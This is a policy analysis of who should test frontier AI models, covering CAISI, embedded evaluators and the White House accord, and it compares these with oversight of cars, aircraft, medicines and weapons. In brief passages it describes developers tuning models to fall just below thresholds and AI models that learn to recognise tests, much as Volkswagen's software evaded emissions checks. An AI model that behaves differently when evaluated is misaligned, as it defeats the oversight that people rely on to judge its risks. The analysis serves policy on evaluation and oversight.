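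The White House did not answer repeated questions from CBS News about the framework, but there are good reasons to keep parts of it secret. Hickok accepts that publishing the tests could show an enemy which kinds of attack American agencies can and can't detect. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could also train its model to score just below a published threshold. And if officials announced that a model was very good at attacking a certain kind of power station, criminals might try such an attack before the owners had fixed the flaws.

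These reasons apply to the test questions and, less strongly, to the exact threshold. They don't justify keeping secret which agency reviews a model, how long it has, or how a company can challenge the decision. The president has also put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which Crowell & Moring expects to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press for *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) that such appointments make model safety a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, and overshadow privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

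### The restrictions on CAISI

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the executive order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

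Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and another White House official on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He supported the NSA's role and took the risk from foreign spies seriously. But he argued that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models, and that published findings were useful to other researchers.

The halt was not complete, because CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. But in a letter of 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. The administration had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to study this and publish evaluations "as appropriate". The need to hide hacking methods is a poor explanation for withholding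 these findings, since an attacker gains nothing from learning that a chatbot repeats the Chinese government's views.

Khanna also asked why the administration had removed Collin Burns, an AI researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director in April. The White House had found out that he used to work for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, which cites The Washington Post. The concern is reasonable, because a director might favour a former employer over its rivals. But the administration was in a bitter legal dispute with Anthropic at the time. A published rule on past employment, applied to every company's former staff, would have made it easier to tell whether Burns was removed over a conflict of interest or a political grudge.

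There is no public evidence that officials have changed a CAISI test result. But a director who can lose the job within days has little protection if somebody asks them to change one. A fixed term, with dismissal only for stated reasons, would give the director more protection.

### Who could run the tests

The candidates differ in who pays them, who selects them, what they may see and what they may publish.

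| | **Who pays** | **Who selects** | **What they may see** | **What they may publish** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Government staff** | Taxpayers | The government | Whatever access the developer grants or the law requires, plus classified intelligence | Whatever their superiors allow |
| **Federally funded research centres** | Taxpayers, through a sponsoring agency | The Defense Department, under the October proposal | Probably much the same as government staff | Probably whatever the sponsor allows |
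| **Licensed private assessors** | Usually the developer | Usually the developer, from an approved list | The company's controls, records and rules | Depends on the licence |
| **Accenture at Anthropic** | Anthropic | Anthropic | About as much as an employee | Not settled |
| **Auditors under the White House accord** | The company | The company | Enough to check the company's internal controls | No public duty announced |

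**Government staff** don't depend on developers' fees and can use secret intelligence. Khan thinks a government team could be faster to build and more independent than a new industry of assessors, because the United States has only about five frontier developers. The trouble at CAISI is the best argument against relying on government staff alone. AISI has a similar weakness, because it is part of a government department whose ministers also want AI companies to invest in Britain.

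**Federally funded research centres** do long-term research for American government agencies and are often run by universities or nonprofits. In October the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Defense Department appoint some of them, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, to assess frontier models. These centres already have secure buildings, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Officials would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud computing services for government use after an outside assessment.

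This would separate running the test from deciding what follows and make the testers somewhat more independent of the White House. But the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would also appoint the centres and hold their contracts. A centre might therefore hesitate to report that the NSA's threshold was badly designed. Congress could reduce this problem by funding one centre through a civilian agency to review the others' work. The federation acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time and money, and the whole review lasts at most 30 days.

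**Licensed private assessors** would work more like accountants. Under OpenAI's proposal, large developers would hire an independent firm every year to audit whether they were following safety requirements, including their own safety frameworks. Khan warns that the certified firms and agreed standards this would require don't exist yet. If a developer follows a weak framework, an auditor who checks only for compliance with it will still give a good report.

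The small number of customers makes the payment problem worse. An assessor that earned the same amount from each of five developers would lose a fifth of its income by offending one. A public body could collect a fee from every developer and assign the assessors itself. The developers would still pay, but they couldn't punish a firm for an unwelcome report by hiring another. An assessor might still want other work from a developer it tests, so the licence should limit such work.

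### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer over a long period instead of testing a finished model for a few weeks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced such an arrangement on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. The evaluators will be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand such work.

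Embedded evaluators could answer questions that a government team with a 30-day window can't. For example, they might notice that a manager had cancelled a worrying test, or that a model had started behaving strangely halfway through training. They can also report incidents, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. But Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

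Anthropic chose Accenture and will pay it directly. In the long term, Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a common pool or from governments, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The deal isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and practitioners set out stricter conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full control over what they write, to publish their methods and the terms of their access, and to have no other significant business with the developer. A developer could pay for an evaluation, but the payment could not depend on the findings. Accenture would probably fail the condition on other business because it has a joint business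 group with Anthropic. The researchers also wanted each developer to use several evaluators and let those evaluators say where they disagree.

Nonprofit evaluators avoid some of these conflicts but have others. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and was discussing an embedded role at Anthropic that it would fund itself. AFP reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the 12 organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum share staff, board members and donors. One METR board member, for example, was also a founding adviser at Transluce, another evaluator. Bak-Coleman also argues that much of their money comes from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement strongly interested in catastrophic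 risks.

If a government asked METR to check Transluce's work, their shared connections would make the check less independent than it appeared. Such connections don't make a test result wrong, and donors who fear catastrophe might encourage evaluators to exaggerate a danger rather than hide it. But the government would do better to add a reviewer without those connections, such as a university statistics department or a national laboratory.

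### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on auditors that the companies hire themselves. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made four commitments in September, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out:

- internal controls to check how models behave during training and use, including whether they break into other systems;
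- an internal team to make sure the controls work;
- an outside auditor to check this independently;
- a committee of independent board members to review the audits and make the company fix any problems.

On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to CNA (2026). They also promised minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim for the board committee to meet by then. No deadline has been announced for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

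The auditor's main task is to find out whether the company's controls work, not how dangerous its model is. An auditor could correctly report that a company's monitoring catches 99% of attempted break-ins without learning whether the model could help someone make a virus. The outside auditor only runs the check, while the company writes the minimum standards, selects and pays the auditor, and has its own board decide what to do about the findings.

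President Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. He told reporters that the companies had to "self-police" and that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has also opened an investigation into several AI companies. These agencies can punish a company after something goes wrong, but none is set up to test a model before release.

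Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role remained for government testers if companies hired their own. One answer is to divide the work by subject, so that a private auditor can check a company's logs and internal rules while government staff test for dangers that can't be assessed without secret knowledge. Government staff should also repeat a sample of the auditor's work, because nobody else has that job under the accord.

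### The argument over publication

People who favour publishing test results usually cite trust as one reason. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public had a right to know how the government interpreted the law. Hickok adds that few foreign governments will accept an American intelligence agency's assurance that a model is safe if they can't see the evidence.

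Publishing also lets outsiders find mistakes. CAISI and AISI gave different estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind the frontier, and readers could work out why only because both agencies had published their work.

Opponents of full publication point out that a detailed report can teach attackers how to get past a model's safeguards, and that publishing test questions makes them less useful for future tests. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and a company that expects an embarrassing report may stop giving access to a tester that relies on voluntary cooperation. This last risk seems manageable so far. AISI published unflattering findings about GPT-6 Astra in September, and by November it had tested another new model before its release.

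The arguments for publication and for secrecy are often right about different parts of the same report. Knowing that a model took over a practice network in three of ten attempts helps an attacker very little, especially when the developer already advertises the model's hacking skills. The exact prompts that got past the model's safeguards would help much more. A government can publish the score, the number of attempts and the token limit while keeping the prompts secret.

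### Between secrecy and full publication

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests publishing thresholds but keeping the methods classified. American export controls have long worked this way. The government published the encryption key length or computer speed at which the rules applied, so companies could tell whether they needed permission, but kept its assessment methods secret. Hacking ability is much harder to measure than key length, so a public threshold for AI would probably have to use something simpler, such as the computing power used in training. Developers would submit models above the threshold, and officials would use the classified tests to determine which of those were dangerous.

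Delaying summaries would give companies time to fix flaws before publication. A government could promise to publish a short report 60 days after each model's release, whatever the result. The date needs to be fixed in advance, because an agency that publishes only when it chooses can select its results, as a developer can. If the agency has to withhold a report, it could at least list the model, the test dates and the reason. In October, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists from 34 countries proposed something similar for accidents, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*. They wanted a new institution to set safety standards and keep a register of serious incidents, which it would eventually make public.

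Khan suggests that a company that writes the report itself should give a regulator the full version and publish one with the trade secrets removed. Someone independent would settle disputes over what to remove, because otherwise a company could hide an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret.

Legislators can receive information that the public can't. A proposed American law, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to inform congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it received a report of a serious incident. In Britain, Parliament has received information less formally. In September AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. But legislators rarely have the technical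 staff to judge a test's quality, and they may not be free to discuss classified findings.

That requires outside reviewers with security clearances, who can examine the methods without publishing them. They can check a sample of the transcripts instead of repeating the whole evaluation. If the testers marked 5% of the transcripts wrongly and the reviewers re-mark 50 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The reviewers should also attempt some of the tasks themselves and ask to see the threshold as it stood before the test. They could then tell the public whether the testers followed their plan, even if the plan had to stay secret.

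## How do regulators of cars, aircraft, medicines and weapons get independent evidence?

Regulators of cars, aircraft, medicines and weapons also depend on companies that know far more about their products than officials do. None of them repeats all of a company's tests. Each controls some decision the company would otherwise make, such as which car goes to the laboratory, and leaves much of the rest to the company. Five questions help compare them: who picks the sample, who runs the test, what right of access the tester has, what the test costs, and how it has failed.

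### Car emissions and Volkswagen

A carmaker needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling a new model in the United States. The company runs five standard tests and sends the EPA the results. The EPA then repeats some of the tests at its own laboratory in Michigan, on cars it selects partly at random and partly by risk, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018).

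In the laboratory, the car's wheels turn on rollers while the driver follows a speed pattern set by regulation. The main city test lasts 1,874 seconds, and the driver must speed up and slow down at the same moments every time. This makes the results comparable, but it also makes the test easy for software to recognise. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software turned the emissions controls fully on only during official tests, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog.

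Carmakers also had to test some customers' cars after 10,000 and 50,000 miles, but those tests used the same standard patterns, so they didn't expose the software either. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed it by driving the cars on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired them after European researchers had found diesel cars exceeding emissions limits on the road. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), they put portable measuring equipment in three cars, drove each over five routes in California, and had two of the cars tested on rollers at the state's laboratory.

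| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the rollers | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| **B** | About 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| **C** | Not tested | At or below the limit on most routes, about 10 times the limit on steep hills |

Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as on the rollers, even though its engine was already warm when the road tests began, which should have reduced emissions. Car C cleaned its exhaust in the same general way as car B and weighed about a tonne more during the tests, yet it usually met the limit. Driving a diesel car outside a laboratory therefore does not inevitably cause excess emissions.

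The choice of road also affected the results. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, car B averaged six times the limit. On flat stretches with the cruise control on, it fell below the limit and would have passed a test confined to those stretches.

The team rented two of the cars and got the third from a private owner, so it didn't need the makers' permission. Thompson and colleagues didn't name the makes and warned that their conclusions applied only to these three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens. The project award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). By January 2017, the US government's case had led to charges against six Volkswagen executives and employees and $4.3 billion in penalties.

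The EPA gave its inspector general three reasons for missing the fraud. Diesels were a very small share of American cars and didn't seem to deserve special attention, Volkswagen had not disclosed the software as the law required, and the EPA had relied entirely on the standard tests. But the EPA had seen this general kind of cheating before. It caught Volkswagen with two undisclosed devices in 1974, and later brought similar cases against General Motors and Ford.

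Existing regulations already let the EPA test a car under any conditions likely in normal use, as it told carmakers in a one-page letter a week after accusing Volkswagen (Bunker, 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). The same regulations required companies to supply production cars on request. The EPA began using altered versions of the standard tests, new tests, and portable equipment on the road. In January 2017 it accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal device in diesel Jeeps and Ram trucks. West Virginia researchers also tested these models, and *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars* (Besch, Chalagalla and Carder) reported emissions of 4 to 8 times the limit for the 2015 Jeeps and up to about 25 times for the Ram.

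The inspector general concluded in 2018 that the EPA's new methods were effective, but recommended that the agency set measures of success for its testing programme.

AI testers can copy the main remedy for cheating on emissions tests, which is to vary the test without warning and examine the product that customers have. The measurement is harder to copy, because a high-emitting car produces the evidence whenever someone drives it, while a model that could help make a weapon may answer millions of ordinary questions without revealing that ability. Investigators could also find Volkswagen's cheating software, whereas an AI model's learned ability to recognise tests may leave nothing similar to find.

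### Crash tests and anonymous purchase

Euro NCAP, a European safety body backed by governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, rates the safety of new cars with up to five stars. National governments separately set the legal minimum safety standards. A carmaker can nominate its own model and pay for the test, but Euro NCAP decides how to obtain the cars. It needs up to four cars for each assessment and usually buys them anonymously from dealers if the model is already on sale. The carmaker learns the cars' identification numbers only once they are at the laboratory, according to Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained*.

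If a car isn't on sale yet, Euro NCAP picks examples at random from early production, either at the factory or from a list supplied by the maker. This is less independent than buying from a dealer, but buyers need the rating when the model goes on sale. Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), in force since January 2026, is meant to prevent companies from using specially prepared cars. If inspectors find a prototype part, Euro NCAP repeats the test. For the company's next two models, it also rules out the list method and waits until at least a month after customers start receiving the cars before selecting any.

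Under Euro NCAP's rules, the party that nominates a car pays for the test and normally chooses the laboratory from an approved group. But no brand can use the same laboratory more than three times in a row, which limits how much a laboratory can gain by pleasing one customer. Euro NCAP also publishes the car's software version with the result. Safety equipment that requires a paid subscription doesn't count as standard.

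A maker that gets a bad result can ask for another test, and the new result replaces the old one. To do this, the maker has to find the cause, change its production line, arrange to fix the cars already built and pay for the work, so the second score reflects a real improvement in what customers own. These conditions are much stricter than those for an AI developer that runs several versions of a model on a leaderboard and publishes the best score.

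The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, enforces safety standards by buying cars anonymously and having them tested. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards, and the government doesn't approve them before sale. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a 2013 description of its compliance office, the agency buys a selection of new cars from dealers each year and pays independent laboratories to test them. An apparent failure leads to an investigation and possibly a recall. A company doesn't know which of its models NHTSA will pick, so it has a reason to make all of them comply.

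However, carmakers know the tests in advance and can design for them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, used to run one of its frontal crash tests only on the driver's side. In 2016 it tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating for the driver's side, and only one would have earned that rating for the passenger side. Some makers had strengthened the side it tested. A published test can therefore make cars safer in the tested crash without making them much safer in a slightly different one.

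An AI tester can also obtain a model as an ordinary customer would. But a developer can change a closed model every week or use different filters for different accounts, while a car stays much the same after it leaves the dealer, apart from software updates. Euro NCAP records the software version of each car it tests because of these updates. AI testers can record the model version too, but they need to repeat their tests more often. If they want to find a dangerous ability before criminals get it, they also can't wait until the model is on sale.

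### Boeing and the delegation of certification

Aircraft regulators depend on companies more than crash testers do. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner's design before airlines can fly it, but it lets manufacturers do much of the checking. Boeing, for example, prepares the aircraft and runs most of the tests. Some of its employees then check the results on the FAA's behalf under a system called Organization Designation Authorization. The FAA can keep any part of this work for itself and can refuse the certificate. The company pays these employees, which saves the government money, and they know its aircraft well.

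Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had given the model larger engines, which affected its stability in certain conditions, so it added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor, and on both flights false readings made it push the nose down repeatedly.

The most detailed official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records. They found that Boeing had not told pilots that the MCAS software existed. In a simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software, a delay the pilot judged catastrophic. Federal guidance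 assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not share the test result with the FAA, and no rule required it to.

The Boeing employees who represented the FAA inside the company were supposed to prevent such gaps. In 2013 one of them agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training. In 2016 another raised concerns about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor readings, both central to the crashes, but did not pass those concerns on to the FAA. Reporting a problem to the government could put these employees in conflict with their managers at Boeing.

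More government staff would not have solved everything. The committee documented several cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own technical experts and sided with Boeing. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of those who answered believed that the agency would not deal with safety concerns, and 34% gave fear of retaliation as a reason why colleagues didn't report them. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules, which the committee took as evidence that the rules were inadequate.

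Congress changed the system in December 2020 but kept delegation. The FAA must now directly approve the company employees who act for it and appoint safety advisers to work with them, according to a House summary in AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. Manufacturers must also run a formal system for managing safety risks. The act authorised more than $75 million to strengthen the FAA's technical workforce. It also removed an earlier instruction to "delegate fully" the functions in a company's procedures manual, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

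Under the U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*, a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer can face a civil penalty for interfering with employees' work for the FAA. Interference includes putting undue pressure on the employees and giving them conflicting work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*.

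These changes did not quickly fix the FAA's oversight. AIN (2021), an aviation news outlet, reported that an audit had found the delegation system still allowed conflicting duties and that interference remained a concern. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because it had been installed improperly. That October, the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, called the FAA's methods for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems "not effective" in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). This audit covered how Boeing built aircraft, not how the FAA certified designs, so it doesn't prove that the 2020 certification reforms failed.

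The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022, but restored part of that power in September 2025. Boeing and the FAA were to issue the certificates in alternate weeks, so that government inspectors could spend more time watching production.

Evaluators who work inside an AI company resemble the Boeing employees who do certification work on the regulator's behalf, especially if the company chooses and pays them. Governments could approve these evaluators individually, give them a protected way to report problems, and make it illegal to interfere with them. Governments could also require developers to disclose unfavourable internal test results.

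Aviation's safety thresholds are much harder to copy. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner must be extremely improbable, on the order of once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support such an estimate with tests of parts, decades of flight records and backup systems in the design. Nobody has agreed on an acceptable chance that a model will help with a serious cyber attack, and evaluators have no comparable record for calculating the actual chance. An airliner's certified design also stays fixed until the regulator approves a change.

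### Medicine trials and inspections

The company developing a new medicine, rather than the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually runs the trials that decide whether the medicine reaches the market. The company designs them, pays hospitals and doctors to treat patients, and submits the results to the FDA. Before the first trial in people, it generally has to send the FDA its plan and wait 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial from starting.

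The FDA can judge medicines independently mainly because it sees the evidence behind the company's summary. It normally receives data on individual patients, so its statisticians can repeat the analysis and check what happened to people who left the trial. The application must describe all the relevant clinical studies, including the unfavourable ones, and companies must enter most later-stage trials in a public register. These requirements make it harder for a company to run ten trials and show officials only the best. AI leaderboards lack this protection when they don't disclose how many model variants a developer tried.

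FDA inspectors can visit a drug company and its trial sites and compare the submitted data with patients' original records. Federal law prohibits the company from refusing a lawful inspection, and the FDA can reject data it can't verify. The company pays for the trials and pays the FDA a fee, about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data in the 2026 financial year. These fees fund much of the FDA's work on medicines, but a company that dislikes a decision can't take its application to a competing American regulator.

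Inspectors can visit only a small share of clinical trial sites. In 2007 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that the FDA had inspected about 1% of them between 2000 and 2005. If one of 100 sites has invented its patients, inspecting five at random has only a 5% chance of including it. The FDA improves its chances by looking for warning signs, such as unusually high enrollment at a site.

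That approach worked in a trial of Ketek, an antibiotic, which enrolled more than 24,000 patients. Inspectors visited the doctor who had enrolled the most, over 400, and found that she had invented some of them. She later went to prison. But in January 2003 FDA managers let outside advisers consider the trial's results without telling them about the problems. The agency approved Ketek in 2004, relying partly on safety reports from other countries. After cases of severe liver damage, the agency withdrew two of the drug's three approved uses in 2007.

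AI testers could adopt most of this system of records. A government could require a developer to register its important safety tests in advance, report every run and keep the transcripts. These transcripts are the closest thing to patients' original records. Officials could then recheck a sample, though they would still need direct access to the model to investigate questions the developer had not asked.

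The trial itself is harder to copy for AI. The FDA approves a medicine for particular illnesses and doses, while customers use the same AI model to write letters, control software and study viruses. A medicine's active ingredient also stays the same during years of trials, whereas a developer may replace a model within months. Drug trials measure how a treatment affects patients who are trying to get better, but people testing a model for misuse have to anticipate users who are trying to make it cause harm.

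### Testing each batch of vaccine

Vaccines get an additional check because their production involves living material, which can vary from one batch to the next. Under federal regulations, the FDA can require a manufacturer to send samples and test records from each batch, and can block distribution until it releases the batch. The FDA doesn't have to repeat every test. In Europe, national authorities can send samples to an official laboratory under the EU's medicines directive of 2001. The laboratory has 60 days to finish, and other EU countries recognise its certificate, so they don't have to repeat the tests.

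In 1955, the United States learned the risk of relying on manufacturers' records. Cutter Laboratories released batches of polio vaccine that still contained live virus, and the resulting infections paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. Cutter had found live virus in some earlier batches, but the rules did not require it to report them. Officials saw records only of the batches that had passed, so they did not know how often the process failed. The government suspended the vaccination programme, checked the manufacturers and tightened its safety tests.

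AI models are easier to sample than physical products because copies of the same weights are identical. A government that tests one copy has tested the weights in all of them, although filters and settings can still differ. It could treat each new version as a new batch, check the fingerprint of the weights and run a short set of tests. But 60 days would be far too long for a model that changes every week, so officials would need a rule about which changes were large enough to require a full test.

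A mistake is also much harder to correct when model weights are easy to copy. A health authority can quarantine a bad batch of vaccine and recall the remaining bottles, but nobody can recall published weights. A check before release is therefore more valuable for open-weight models than for products that a company can take back.

### The Pentagon's operational tests

The law protects the independence of the Pentagon's weapons testing office. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after complaints that the armed services were buying weapons without enough realistic testing. The president appoints the director, the Senate confirms the appointment, and the director reports to the defence secretary rather than to the officials who develop and buy weapons.

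The armed services have their own test units, which run the trials with soldiers, sailors and pilots under conditions meant to resemble combat. The director decides how many weapons a major programme needs for its tests, approves the test plan and monitors the testing. Title 10 of the US Code gives the director access to any Defense Department records needed for the job. It also bars the contractor's employees from taking part in these tests unless they would do the same work when the weapon was in use, so a company can't send engineers to keep a weapon working if soldiers would have to manage without them.

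A major weapon generally can't move from limited to full production until the tests are complete and the director has reported on them to the defence secretary and Congress. The director can't cancel a weapon, but an unfavourable report gives others good reason to do so. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun after it performed poorly in tests. The programme had already cost about $1.8 billion.

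The programme being tested pays most of the cost of testing. The office has estimated in past reports that operational testing typically adds about 1% to a programme's cost. For a $10 billion weapon, that would be $100 million, much less than the cost of buying a weapon that doesn't work.

The F-35 fighter shows how a legal barrier can lose much of its effect. Its formal operational tests lasted from 2018 to 2023, largely because the Pentagon had trouble building a simulator for the hardest air battles. By the time the Defense Department approved full production in March 2024, Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft under the rules for limited production. The director had stayed independent, but much of the fleet had already been built when the tests ended.

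Staff cuts can also weaken an independent tester. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 military and civilian staff to 46 and ended its contractor support, saying this would remove duplication and save more than $300 million a year. The director's legal duties stayed the same. The law requires the director to have "sufficient" professional staff but doesn't set a number. Congress could better protect such an office by setting a minimum budget or requiring notice before large cuts.

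Governments could apply most of the Pentagon's legal arrangements for weapons testing to AI. A law could give a testing director access to records and the right to report directly to the legislature. It could also let developers explain how a model works while keeping them out of the scored test. Tests in which a model carries out realistic attacks on defended networks would be closer to the Pentagon's operational tests than sets of questions are.

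However, the Pentagon is the customer, so it writes the requirements for a weapon and can refuse to buy more. AI developers sell mainly to businesses and the public, so a government needs some other power to delay a release. Staged access for trusted partners is the closest equivalent of limited production, because a developer can still withdraw a closed model from a small group. But staged access could repeat the F-35's problem. If the developer steadily expands the group while tests continue, the model may be in wide use before officials reach a conclusion.

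### The argument over an FDA for AI

Several writers have proposed that governments regulate AI much as they regulate medicines. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued for a new agency that would review some algorithms before companies could sell or use them. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop made a more detailed comparison in *Safe before Sale* (2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute. They argued that developers of advanced models should have to demonstrate safety, as drug companies do, and that regulators should be able to examine the important evidence themselves. Their strongest point is that a company that can't sell a product without convincing evidence has a reason to produce that evidence and answer regulators' questions.

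Critics point out that this power can also do harm. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that a law requiring proof that medicines worked had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and harmed patients more than it helped them. Other researchers have disputed his figures, but delaying useful AI models could also do harm. The people who would have benefited from a delayed model may never know. Officials get more blame for approving a dangerous product than for holding back a useful one, so they may be too cautious.

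The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a deeper objection in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). They argue that an AI system's safety depends on who uses it and for what, so testing the model alone can't establish that it is safe. For example, a request for a persuasive email may not reveal whether the user is sending an advertisement or trying to steal a password. On this view, it makes little sense to certify a model as safe.

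This is a good argument against a general certificate of safety, but a weaker one against government testing. Officials can still measure whether a model can take over a practice network or whether its safeguards stop common attacks, and use the results to warn hospitals and banks. The Pentagon's testers similarly report what a missile did, under which conditions, and how well that matches its intended job, without declaring it safe in everyone's hands.

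The same distinction helps governments decide what to borrow from older industries. They can write rules about access, records and conflicts of interest without knowing exactly what a safe model is, but they need that knowledge to forbid release above a certain score. Such a ban would be easier to defend once evaluators had good evidence linking the score to real harm.

The table matches each older practice with the closest one now used for AI.

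| Older practice | Closest AI practice | What the AI practice lacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Road tests of diesel cars** | GAO's tests of four chatbots without telling their developers | An agreed limit for judging the results |
| **Anonymous purchase for crash tests** | CAISI's and AISI's tests of open-weight models they download | A way to fix or recall the copies already in use |
| **FAA delegation to Boeing staff** | Accenture's evaluators inside Anthropic | Government approval of the evaluators and a legal ban on interference |
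| **FDA review of trial data** | The AI Office's requests for developers' documents | A register of all important tests, including unfavourable ones |
| **Vaccine batch release** | CAISI's review of Fable 5's safeguards before the model returned to the market | A regular procedure with a deadline for each new version |
| **Operational weapons tests** | AISI's tests of AI agents on simulated company networks | A legal duty to finish testing before wide release |
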